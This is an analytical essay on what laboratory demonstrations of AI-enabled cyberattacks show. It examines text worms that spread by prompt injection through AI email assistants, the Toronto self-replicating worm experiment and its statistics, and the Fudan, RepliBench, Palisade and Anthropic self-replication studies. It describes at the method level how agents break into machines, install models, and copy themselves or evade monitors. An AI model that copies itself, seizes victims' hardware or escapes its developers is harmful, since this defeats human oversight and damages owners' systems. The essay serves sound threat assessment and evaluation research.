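# Judging threat claims from laboratory demonstrations of AI-enabled cyberattacks

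## What is claimed when a laboratory demonstrates an AI attack?

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computers in which an AI model does work that a human attacker, or a program with fixed instructions, would otherwise do, such as looking for a way in, writing the code to use it, and deciding what to try after a failure. Since 2024, researchers at universities, AI companies and research groups have built systems that do this inside closed test networks, and some of those systems also copied themselves from machine to machine. Several of the researchers concluded that a new kind of threat had arrived. Some security practitioners answered that the experiments showed much less than that. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different claims.

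### Worms, and what AI changes

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without a person's help. Each machine it takes over becomes a base for attacking others. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that each further victim therefore costs the attacker almost nothing. Two worms from 2017 are the usual examples of the damage this can cause. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. NotPetya spread around the world later that year and, by one estimate, cost more than $10 billion. Both used the same flaw in Microsoft Windows, for which Microsoft had released a fix months before either worm struck.

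That flaw was a vulnerability, which is a flaw or misconfiguration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. A factory password that nobody changed is another. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so owners can halt the spread by repairing the flaws those exploits use. The worry about AI is that a worm might find a different way into each machine, in which case no single repair would stop it.

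The AI in these demonstrations is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text and can write commands and code as well as prose. By itself a model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness runs each command the model writes, returns the result, and records what has failed. A model that pursues a goal over many such steps is an agent. Guan and colleagues credit their harness with much of what their system achieved, so a test result reflects the model and harness together, and the same model could score quite differently with another harness.

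Many of the experiments use open-weight AI models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model (the numbers set during training) and run it without the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but no one can centrally shut down a model that people have downloaded, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

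Researchers run these tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying out attacks and defences. The result is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that something is possible under conditions the researchers chose. An observed campaign, such as WannaCry, is a set of attacks on real victims that investigators have documented. Researchers set up every target in a proof of concept and can record every step, but they also decide how hard the targets are to attack. Investigators of a campaign study attacks on real victims and often have to guess at the attacker's tools.

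### Two things called an "AI worm"

The phrase "AI worm" has two meanings in the research literature, and they describe different dangers to different people.

In one sense, the worm is a piece of text. The best-known example is Morris-II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built and named after an internet worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that use a language model to draft replies. An assistant stores an incoming message, later retrieves it as background for a reply, and follows the instructions inside it. These include copying the text into the outgoing mail, where the next assistant picks it up. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) uses "promptware" for the wider family of text, images and audio that make an AI application behave like malware.

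The Morris-II team tested their text on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, whose email archive is public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same analysis cautions that "zero click" means the recipient need not open anything, but the application must still store, retrieve and process the hostile text automatically. More recently, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawWorm*, studied attacks that pass between agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with over 40,000 active installations. Some surveys, such as *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), reserve the term "AI worms" for such self-copying text.

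In the other meaning, the worm is a program that uses a model to break into ordinary computers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe a version that carries the model's parameters as it spreads, or downloads them again, and then runs the model on the machines it has compromised. Guan and colleagues, whose worm at the University of Toronto is also of this kind, distinguish the two kinds by the model's role. They describe the model as the victim or medium of a worm made of text, whereas in their worm the model plans and carries out the attack.

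A company that uses no AI assistants is not at risk from Morris-II, but a worm that breaks into machines threatens anyone with a vulnerable computer it can reach, even if they have never used AI. Limiting what an assistant may do with incoming mail would help against Morris-II but would not protect an unpatched server. A success rate measured for one kind of worm is not evidence about the other.

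### Why researchers build attacks at all

Building malware to warn people about malware is risky. The 1988 worm that gave Morris-II its name, which Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* lists among experimental worms, quickly became an internet-wide disaster. Guan and colleagues discuss this risk before their introduction. They restricted access to the code, left details out of the paper, and chose not to add features that would hide the worm.

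Their case for going ahead is partly that the work serves as a warning. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* and hoped it would bring forward work on countermeasures. For policy, a similar argument starts from what *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A demonstration is one of the few kinds of evidence governments can get before anyone is hurt.

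Researchers also run demonstrations to measure what models can do. In earlier evaluations, small open-weight models had seemed too weak to pose much threat of this kind, and Guan and colleagues wanted to know whether a better harness would change that conclusion. Zhou and Freeman measured successive small models to estimate how fast they were improving. Demonstrations can also give defenders something to practise on. The Toronto group plans to release its test network, but not the worm, so that others can try out defences in it.

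These purposes conflict. To measure how well a model reasons about an attack, a researcher removes other obstacles, because if a firewall stops a worm in the first minute, the researcher learns little about the model. This is sound experimental practice, but the experiment then addresses a narrower question than the one that worries readers of the warning.

### Four claims

People who say that an attack is "possible", "real" or "here" may be making any of four claims.

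| Claim | What it asserts | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system can do something under stated conditions | A controlled experiment that records the conditions, the number of trials and the failures |
| Usability | A real attacker could do it against real, defended targets | Trials on networks with repaired machines, monitoring and staff who respond, at a cost an attacker would accept |
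| Use | Attackers are doing it or will do it | For the present, traces on victims' machines or in attackers' accounts; for the future, attackers' incentives and the base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases) |
| Harm | Its use causes damage of a stated size | Counts of victims and losses, and an estimate of what attackers would have done anyway |

Test conditions can keep a capability result from carrying over to real networks. When Anthropic, the AI company where Zhou and Freeman work, tested a self-copying program in 2026, the target machines required no password. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, immediately pointed this out, Nolan reports. A target without a password lets researchers measure whether a program can copy itself and get a model running, but not whether it could have broken in. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, likened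 many test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* and thought that results might look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that large models run to hundreds of gigabytes and that moving that much data around a monitored network would probably attract attention. These objections are all consistent with the programs having done what their makers reported.

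Even if an attack would work against defended targets, attackers might not use it. Guan and colleagues themselves observe that most real attacks rely on known vulnerabilities, unrepaired systems and misconfigurations, and a criminal who already gets in that way needs a reason to switch. The same fact also favours the worm, however, because it exploits those weaknesses. Evidence of whether anyone has switched has to come from threat intelligence, meaning reports by companies and governments on attackers and their methods, drawn from data they hold. For example, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) documents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers misused its models. Bengio and colleagues likewise found growing evidence of AI in real attacks. These findings support a use claim about AI assistance to attackers, but a claim about a self-spreading AI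 worm is much more specific and needs its own evidence.

Evidence that attackers used AI does not establish that it caused harm either. An attack may fail, defenders may contain it, or it may replace an older attack that would have done the same damage. The last case concerns marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what attackers could already do without it. Anthropic's investigators try to estimate something close to this with a measure they call "uplift", which is how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. The comparison is hard to make because nobody observes the attack that the same people would have carried out with older tools.

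If an AI worm had spread through a real, defended company, that alone would prove such an attack is possible. But the absence of known victims does not refute a laboratory result, and a critic who claims it does makes the same mistake as an alarmed headline writer, in the other direction.

### "AI worms are no longer theoretical"

Guan and colleagues wrote that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical", and similar statements appeared throughout 2026, including in headlines from Forrester and Live Science.

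The Toronto experiment supports a claim about capability. It showed that one program could combine a model's reasoning with self-copying and run on the computing power of the machines it captured, which had been an open question. The experiment used a simulated network in which every target had at least one vulnerability and no defensive software was running. Morris-II had already demonstrated the capability for worms made of text.

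As a usability claim, the sentence goes beyond what that experiment showed. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find scarce targets in a mostly hardened network or survive active monitoring. They add that these limits do not constrain the class of threat, because the combination of abilities exists regardless. That is a fair defence of the capability claim, but a hospital's security team cannot use it to estimate their own exposure.

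A reader who takes the sentence to mean that such worms are loose is reading it as a use claim. Press coverage made this reading easy. Scientific American opened by saying that malware powered by easily accessible AI models "is here", and explained further down that the prototype ran in an isolated virtual environment and would not be infecting any computers. Only an observed campaign could make the sentence true in this sense, and a carefully contained experiment cannot provide that observation.

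Readers usually infer the harm an AI attack would do from the examples presented alongside the demonstration. Guan and colleagues open their introduction with WannaCry and NotPetya, and their laboratory's website lists water systems, energy, health care and finance among the things at risk. Neither the past attacks nor the list measures what an AI worm would do. The comparison with the 2017 attacks is shaky at least on speed, because Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to take days to double its numbers, whereas WannaCry did most of its damage within days. Defenders would have more time to react, though Zhou and Freeman also think such a worm would be hard to shut down.

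Forecasts undergo the same shift, from what AI could do to what attackers will do with it. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models may be months away from being "capable enough" to copy themselves across household devices. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) opens with the worms soon infesting people's homes. Anyone could check the original prediction by repeating the laboratory test with newer small models. For the CBS version to come true, someone would also have to build and release such a worm, and many people would have to have left their televisions open to attack.

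## What did the 2026 Toronto worm experiment show?

Guan and colleagues published their paper on the worm on 2 June 2026. News outlets repeated its main figures within a day, and outside experts disagreed about what the figures meant. The paper gives enough raw counts for readers to check them, and one of its headline percentages is wrong.

### How the experiment worked

The team built an imitation company network out of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on laboratory servers. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four stood in for a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. Five of the Linux machines counted as having a GPU, the kind of chip a language model needs to run at a useful speed.

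The attacker already controlled one machine inside the network at the start of each run, so the experiment did not test whether the worm could get into a company from outside. The worm was given no information in advance about the network's layout or weak points. It then ran for seven days without human help, and the team repeated this 15 times. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, which they do not name. It fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the kind found in data centres or expensive workstations.

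The researchers planted at least one vulnerability on every machine. Some were software flaws listed in a public catalogue, including the Windows flaw that WannaCry used. Others were general weaknesses, such as a factory password or a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. Nobody publishes an exploit for one company's badly written web form, so the program had to work out the details itself on those machines. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended.

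The experiment counted a machine as taken over only if the program gained administrator control, which is stricter than necessary because a worm can often copy itself with fewer rights. The program's own logs were unreliable evidence of success because it could change its own code, and did so several times. After each run, a separate script therefore logged in to every machine and looked for traces of a takeover, and another check tested from outside whether the program held administrator rights. Guan and colleagues report the results on which the logs and these checks agree, so the takeover and replication figures are fairly reliable. The number of vulnerabilities identified is less reliable because it depends on another language model to check whether the program's written guess matched the planted flaw.

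### What happened in the 15 runs

In an average week the worm identified the planted flaw on 31.3 machines, took over 23.1 of them, and got a working copy of itself running on 20.4. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

The paper also counts individual attempts on machines, across all 15 runs together:

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage | Machines per run |
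|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt begun | 954 | | |
| Correct flaw identified | 785 | 82% | 31.3 |
| Administrator control gained | 346 | 44% | 23.1 |
| Copy of the worm running | 306 | 88% | 20.4 |

By Guan and colleagues' own counts, the 44% success rate applies only to the 785 attempts in which the program had already found the right flaw, although they describe it as the rate over all attempts. Of all 954 attempts, 36% ended in a takeover and 32% in a running copy of the program.

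The best evidence that the worm adapted to its targets is that it did about as well against general weaknesses as against published flaws. Its average success rate per machine was 55% for the weaknesses and 52% for the published flaws. A program that only replayed known exploits should have done much worse on the weaknesses, which have no ready-made exploits. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against recent flaws, which supports the same conclusion. For two of the three machines with recent flaws, however, it had a document containing public instructions for the exploit. That result therefore shows that it could follow new instructions, which is easier than working out an attack from just the announcement of a flaw.

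The AI worm also made many errors. When it found the right flaw but still failed, faulty code or commands were the cause two-thirds of the time. It compromised the machine with the flaw that WannaCry exploited in only 8 of the 15 runs, after 30 attempts. It compromised a machine with the flaw behind the 2017 data breach at Equifax, the credit-reporting company, once in 54 attempts. A conventional worm would probably have done better on those machines, because its writer tests the exploit in advance. The AI worm could attack a much wider range of targets but was less reliable against any one of them.

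The number of captured machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, then flattened as the worm ran out of easy targets. In the textbook model of a worm, growth speeds up because each new copy is another attacker. Thirty-three machines may be too few to show that pattern, but these results are still not evidence of explosive growth.

All 15 runs also used the same network, so the paper's margin for takeovers, plus or minus 3.9 machines, measures how much the outcome varied from run to run on that network. It doesn't indicate how the worm would do on a network somebody else had set up.

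The results exclude one further run, in which the researchers had accidentally packed a file of the network's administrator passwords in with the worm. The worm found the file and spread very quickly. When the researchers tried to shut it down, they missed one copy, which spread through the network again. They were right to leave this run out of the averages, but it suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on whether a worm finds one valuable set of passwords, and that a clean-up has to remove every copy.

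### The 73.8% figure

According to the paper, the worm exploited 73.8% of the network on average. But it took over an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70.0%. The published figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of machines whose flaw the worm had identified, so it appears to leave out the other machines. The 61.8% given for replication is a share of all 33.

A set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs. It would be reasonable to exclude those cases, but doing so gives 71%, which is still below the published figure.

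The copy of the paper on the laboratory's website gives 73.8%, and news outlets have repeated the figure. In *A new AI-powered computer worm*, published in Fortune, Goldman (2026) wrote that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines on the network. The Hacker News, a security news site, wrote that it broke into three-quarters of the hosts it "actively targeted". This is closer to the denominator that produces the figure, but that denominator, 31.3, is the number of machines whose flaw the worm identified, and the worm may well have targeted the others too.

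A four-percentage-point difference is too small to change anyone's mind about whether the worm works, but it would matter in a risk model, a calculation that estimates harm from the chance of each step in an attack and the damage a successful attack would do. The 44% would matter more there, because multiplying it by the 82% and the 88% gives the right answer only if each percentage is a share of the successes at the previous stage.

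### How repeated attempts add up

A program that fails in nearly two attempts out of three still took over 70% of the machines, because it could try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 36% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 59% after two attempts, 74% after three, and 89% after five. Guan and colleagues similarly report that single attempts were unreliable, but that different copies of the worm kept returning to the difficult machines, each with a new line of reasoning, until something worked.

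The formula needs two assumptions, and the paper's results for individual machines show that at least one of them fails. The first is that all machines are equally hard. They were not. One Linux machine fell at the first attempt in every run. One web server drew 64 attempts, more than four per run, and fell in four runs out of 15. At the pooled rate of 36%, four attempts should capture a machine about 84% of the time, and here they managed 27%. The six hardest machines together absorbed 310 attempts and yielded 19 takeovers, a success rate of 6%. (The counts for individual machines add up to 337 takeovers, slightly fewer than the 346 in the overall total, but the pattern is far too strong for that to matter.)

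The other assumption is that a failure on a given machine does not change the chance of success on the next attempt. The chance could be lower after a failure, because every copy of the worm used the same model, so a gap in the model's skills would make each copy fail in the same way. Some failed attempts also left the target broken for later ones. The chance could instead be higher, because a password found on one machine sometimes opened another that had resisted earlier attempts. The published counts do not separate these effects from differences in difficulty between machines.

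Retrying helped the worm a great deal on machines of moderate difficulty but very little on hard ones, so its effect on a different set of machines cannot be estimated by raising the average rate to a power. In an average run, about ten machines were still uncompromised after a full week, although nearly all of them had a working way in and nobody was defending them.

### What the test network left out

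Guan and colleagues disclose their test conditions. Besides the planted flaws, the worm had a working low-level login on at least two machines. The network was flat, meaning every machine could reach every other, which they call a worst case. No machine ran antivirus software, an active firewall or endpoint monitoring (software that watches a computer for suspicious behaviour). The systems kept ordinary logs, but nobody acted on them.

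Under these conditions, the worm could retry without consequence. Each run contained about 64 attempts, of which around 40 failed to take over the machine. In a company that monitors its network, every attempt could raise an alarm, so repeated attempts make detection more likely. If monitoring flagged one attempt in twenty, independently each time, to take an illustrative rate, the chance that all 64 would pass unnoticed would be 0.95 to the power of 64, or about 4%. Somebody would still have to respond to the alarm, but a worm that takes five days to reach half of a small network leaves some time to do so.

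The worm is meant to sustain itself by running its model on the machines it captures, but in the 15 main runs a shared pool of GPUs handled the requests from every copy. The team used a shared pool because it had 30 GPUs and wanted to run all 15 networks at once. When the worm captured one of the five machines that counted as having a GPU, it launched further copies but did not install a model there. Guan and colleagues accept that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with a single suitable machine. They argue that it did not inflate the number of machines reached, because the worm can always fall back on a model it already has running elsewhere.

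The researchers tested the missing step separately, on the same five machines with real GPUs attached. Given the administrator passwords, the program installed the model, got it running and launched a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). When it only had to launch a copy, it succeeded in 30 of the 32.

None of the main runs shows a worm that breaks into a machine, starts its own model there, and uses that model to break into the next. The paper combines two experiments to conclude that a worm could do this. The worm captured the GPU machines in about 86% of the runs in which they were exploitable. If the 68.8% rate carries over, about three of the five GPU machines would end up running their own model in an average run. The shared pool let each run make roughly ten simultaneous requests to the model, and three captured machines with the slower of the two GPU types could handle about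 nine. Using the shared pool therefore probably does not invalidate the conclusion, at least for the stage after the worm has captured those machines.

All of this assumes that five of the network's 33 machines have such a GPU. The paper estimates that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, but that figure does not show how many hospitals or accountancy firms have one on the premises. A worm could also use GPUs it had captured elsewhere, and the experiment assumes that it has some at the start of each run. It would then depend on an outside connection that the network's owner might cut.

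### "A present capability"

Guan and colleagues conclude that an autonomous, self-copying AI adversary is "a present capability". They generalise from one artificial network by claiming that the experiment's limits "do not constrain the threat class". They argue that generated reasoning, self-copying and captured computing power combine into a self-sustaining process, regardless of the limits of the current model's abilities or the stealth features they left out.

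The argument is a good one for those two limits, because a handicap is no reason to dismiss a demonstration that works in spite of it. The model dates from 2025 and failed mostly by writing faulty code, which newer models do less often. Leaving out hiding features made the prototype weaker than a criminal's version might be.

Their list omits the network. A worm sustains itself only if each copy produces, on average, at least one more before somebody removes it, and that depends on the surrounding machines as much as on the program. In the Toronto runs, 32% of attempts produced a new copy, so a copy needed about three attempts to replace itself, and nobody was removing copies. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, and the program spent equal effort on all of them, a copy would need about thirty attempts. The same program might die out if staff isolated infected machines. The worm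 was self-sustaining on a flat network full of vulnerabilities, and the experiment cannot show how far that result extends to other networks.

"A present capability" is therefore accurate as a capability claim with those conditions attached. On usability, the paper argues that models will improve and that attackers can add what the researchers withheld, but it reports no trial. It also reports no sighting of such a worm in use. Its main argument about harm is that the worm runs on its victims' hardware, so each new victim costs the attacker nothing and attackers could afford to go after many more targets. That zero cost is inferred from the design, and nobody measured what an attacker would spend. The largest cost would presumably be building the harness, which the researchers credit with making a small model good enough.

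Whether the capability is "present" also depends on the hardware. The Toronto worm, described as a present capability in June, needs a powerful GPU somewhere, whose computing power weaker devices can use. In October, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reported Anthropic's forecast that such a capability was still months away, but that forecast concerns models small enough to run on the household devices themselves.

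### How outside experts reacted

Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos". Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company at first gave to only about 40 organisations, because it feared that hackers would use it to exploit security holes. McGraw's reason was that a freely available model is now enough to drive a worm, and the experiment supports that. His comparison with Mythos is harder to judge, because much of the debate about Mythos was over previously unknown flaws, whereas the Toronto worm used known flaws and common mistakes. Ari Herbert-Voss, whose company RunSybil works on AI security, concluded that organisations that repair their systems at human speed will fall behind.

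The headline of Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) quotes Tom Vazdar, a professor at the Open Institute of Technology, who said that the worm finds another hole when one is patched. The experiment partly supports this, because repairing any single flaw would have protected only the machines that had it and would not have stopped the spread. But the paper's inventory lists one planted route into each machine, and the researchers did not repair a machine during a run to see whether the worm would find a second. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, said in the same article that patching promptly, strong passwords and multifactor authentication still help.

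Papernot himself made the strongest claim, in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report. He said that defending against such a worm takes "a perfectly secure system". That standard is too high for anyone who would accept containing the damage, given how many badly flawed and undefended machines survived his own experiment. An owner who cannot tolerate losing even one machine might agree with him.

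The sceptics mostly accepted the result but objected to the conclusions people drew from it. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called it "at best a lab-based proof of concept" and told Live Science that even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's activity. Dan Lahav, who has no commercial reason to play down AI threats because his company, Irregular, specialises in them, told The Star that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off defences. The high failure rate in the Toronto runs is consistent with clumsiness, but the experiment included no defences, so it could not test whether the worm would set them off. Lahav also expected AI to keep improving. Jamieson O'Reilly, the offensive-security specialist, told Goldman that he saw the result as a warning sign but was not greatly surprised by it.

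*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* finds stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. This seems right, because the worm was almost equally successful against both kinds of flaw, which is direct evidence of adaptation, and the researchers deliberately did not try to make it covert.

David Lie, the source of the "wake-up call" quote in Scientific American, is a colleague of Papernot's at Toronto, and the paper acknowledges his comments on the manuscript. He knows the work better than most of the people quoted but is less independent of it.

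Some of the strongest wording came from the University of Toronto's press office. Its headline, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, goes well beyond the 33 machines with planted flaws used in the experiment, and the text below it describes an "imminent threat" and a worm that can seize an entire network. Hutchins called the idea that it could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", since any device with vulnerable software has always been a possible target. Wright's (2026) Gizmodo article, *‘A Fundamentally New Threat’*, mentions the controlled and isolated network, but its headline calls the worm possibly unstoppable. The Hacker News stated plainly that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the model ran on a shared pool.

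### What other researchers can check

Outsiders can check the paper's arithmetic, but they cannot rerun the worm without the withheld code. Guan and colleagues told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing, and they are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access. The secrecy is understandable given the subject, but it means their central finding depends on a harness that few people have seen.

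The same team built both the worm and the network, and adjusted the harness to deal with failures they saw during development, so they may have unintentionally made a worm that suits this network better than others. The three machines with recent flaws are a partial safeguard, since the model could not have learned about those flaws in training. The team plans to release the test network, which will let other groups try their own programs and defences on it. To find out whether the worm does as well elsewhere, someone with access to it would have to run it, under the same containment, on a network that a different group had designed.

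## What do the other self-replication experiments add?

Other groups have built self-copying systems and tried them on their own test networks, so their results are a partial check on the Toronto worm. Their published success rates range from 6% to 90%, but the rates aren't comparable because the groups defined replication differently. In some experiments a piece of text copied itself into an email. In others a model copied its own files, or a large model installed a small one on a machine that needed no password.

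### What counted as replication before 2026

In their 2024 tests of Morris-II, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi counted a replication when the hostile text reached another email assistant and took effect there. The worm copied no model and installed nothing because every victim already had a model running, so it could fit in an ordinary email. AgentWorm, from March 2026, also spreads as text between AI agents, with a reported 63% success rate across five models. That average could mean that each model passes the text on about two times in three, or that three nearly always do and two hardly ever do. A company that uses one of the five would need the figure for that model.

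In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B each a harness and told each model to make a running copy of itself. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. The team concluded that AI systems had crossed a "red line", a term from international statements that list self-replication among the few things nobody should let an AI system do.

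The LessWrong commentary *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* describes the copies as running on a separate filesystem and mentions "statistical gaps" in the research. The small number of trials is an obvious weakness. Each model had ten trials, and one succeeded in five while the other succeeded in nine. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

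The Fudan models also had nothing to break into. They did roughly what an administrator does when installing a model on a second drive. A worm of this kind needs that skill, but an attack requires much more. A second Fudan paper, in March 2025, reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. That made the finding much broader, but it still covered only copying, not breaking in.

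The UK government's AI Security Institute instead tested the abilities needed for replication separately. RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 families that cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's parameters out of where its developer stores them, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The team tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the parts and were improving fast.

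In 15 of the 20 families, the best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This scoring is generous, because a model needs only a 7% chance per attempt to pass if attempts are independent. Scoring the parts separately also makes the whole look easier than it is, since a model that completed each of four steps 80% of the time would complete all four in a row only 41% of the time.

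In RepliBench, models could rent cloud computers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to keep a copy running. The tasks reflect the worry that a model might escape from its developer and pay for its own computers. The institute, AISI, thought the consequences might range from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. A worm that runs on its victims' computers doesn't need to rent anything, so an identity check would not stop it. The 2026 experiments mostly concern this kind of spread.

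### Palisade's 81%

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, added the step of breaking into the target machine. In Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to get into the machine, and collect login details there. The agent then had to start a model on that machine, with a copy of its own harness and instructions, so that the copy could attack the next target. Palisade tried four kinds of flaw.

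Euronews presented this in May as the first known demonstration of its kind. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) quoted the researchers as saying that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical". The demonstration is the first only if copying without a break-in, as at Fudan, does not count.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but neither model copied itself. The agents could not reach their own parameters, which are on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Claude broke into a machine and set up another company's model on it. It is not evidence that Claude could leave Anthropic's data centres, because Claude would first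 have to steal its own parameters.

The substitution also affects the next step, because once Claude has installed Qwen on a machine, Qwen carries out the next attack from there. If every jump succeeded 81% of the time, three jumps in a row would succeed 53% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B, the better of the two Qwen models tested, succeeded in 33% of its own attempts. If Claude made the first jump and that model made the next two, all three would succeed 9% of the time. Both results assume one attempt per jump, and retries would raise them.

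The Qwen results are less striking but closer to what the word "self-replication" suggests, since those models did copy their own parameters. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. A newer model less than a quarter of its size, running on a single data-centre GPU, succeeded in 33%. Size is evidently a poor predictor of success at this task.

The targets were easy. Live Science described them as intentionally vulnerable, and the website Live in the Future adds that a competent administrator would have fixed the flaws, that the machines had suitable GPUs, and that no intrusion-prevention system was running. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a company. But easy targets do not explain the improvement over time, which is probably the study's most informative result. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded only about 5% of the time.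 Within a year or so, Anthropic's models usually succeeded at this task.

The researchers also told the agents to replicate, and the harness approved every command automatically. The Decoder points out that the experiment tests whether a model can do this, not whether it would try unasked. A criminal who wanted a worm would give the same instruction, so the instruction is realistic for that threat. The missing evidence matters more to someone worried about an AI system acting on its own. The experts Live Science interviewed were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known techniques.

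Palisade also published a simulator that uses its measured success rates and copying times to estimate how fast an AI could spread. Under the simulator's most favourable conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling the number about every 53 minutes. Live in the Future reports that Palisade calls this an upper bound, not a realistic forecast. To keep up that pace, a worm would need a steady supply of machines with GPUs, all as vulnerable as the test targets, and nobody could be removing copies. Every copy would presumably also have to attack as well as Claude does, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen models.

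### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

Machines with data-centre GPUs are much scarcer than televisions and routers, so Zhou and Freeman asked whether a self-copying AI could do without such GPUs. They reported several experiments on 12 October 2026. The headline of their post says that AI models "may be capable" of this, but no single experiment tested the whole claim.

One experiment tested whether a small model could install another on unfamiliar hardware. Drivers and software versions that work on one machine often fail on another, so a conventional worm would need separate instructions for each type. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B to install Llama 3.1 8B on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a computer with a gaming GPU, and a Jetson Nano, a small circuit board that hobbyists use. The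 model succeeded on eight of the nine.

Nolan reports how often attempts worked, which a count of hardware types does not show. The first generation of small models succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, and success rose to as much as 84% when each generation left notes for the next. This suggests that such a worm might improve as it spread, at least on devices like those it had already encountered. But 84% is the highest figure for any later generation, so it overstates what a typical generation achieved.

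A second experiment tested whether cheap devices can run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across the boxes, with each box doing a small part of the calculation and passing the result on. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 1,400 an hour. If a worm needed 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands to take over one new device, an illustrative number, the takeover would take about a day and a half.

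That is slow, and consistent with Zhou and Freeman's forecast of a doubling time of days. But a worm that doubled every three days would still spread from one device to a million in two months if it kept finding devices and nobody removed it.

The TV boxes did not spread anything. 量子位 notes that the researchers divided up the model by hand and that the boxes shared one local network. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so boxes in different homes would have to work together over the internet. If one owner unplugged a box, that copy of the model would stop until another box took over the missing part.

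Even a huge network of hijacked devices would provide only modest computing power. 量子位 relays the researchers' estimate for a network the size of Kimwolf, which consists of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, these could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce a total of 80,000 tokens a second. That is roughly the output of 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which fill about five servers. At the speed the researchers measured, the total would be nearer 52,000 tokens a second. The attraction for an attacker would be that nobody could switch the network off from one place.

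### Four trials out of five

The third experiment comes closest to a worm, and most of the dispute is about it. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, isolated them behind a firewall, and planted a self-copying program on one. The program had to find the other machines, copy itself to them, and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the work and reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle.

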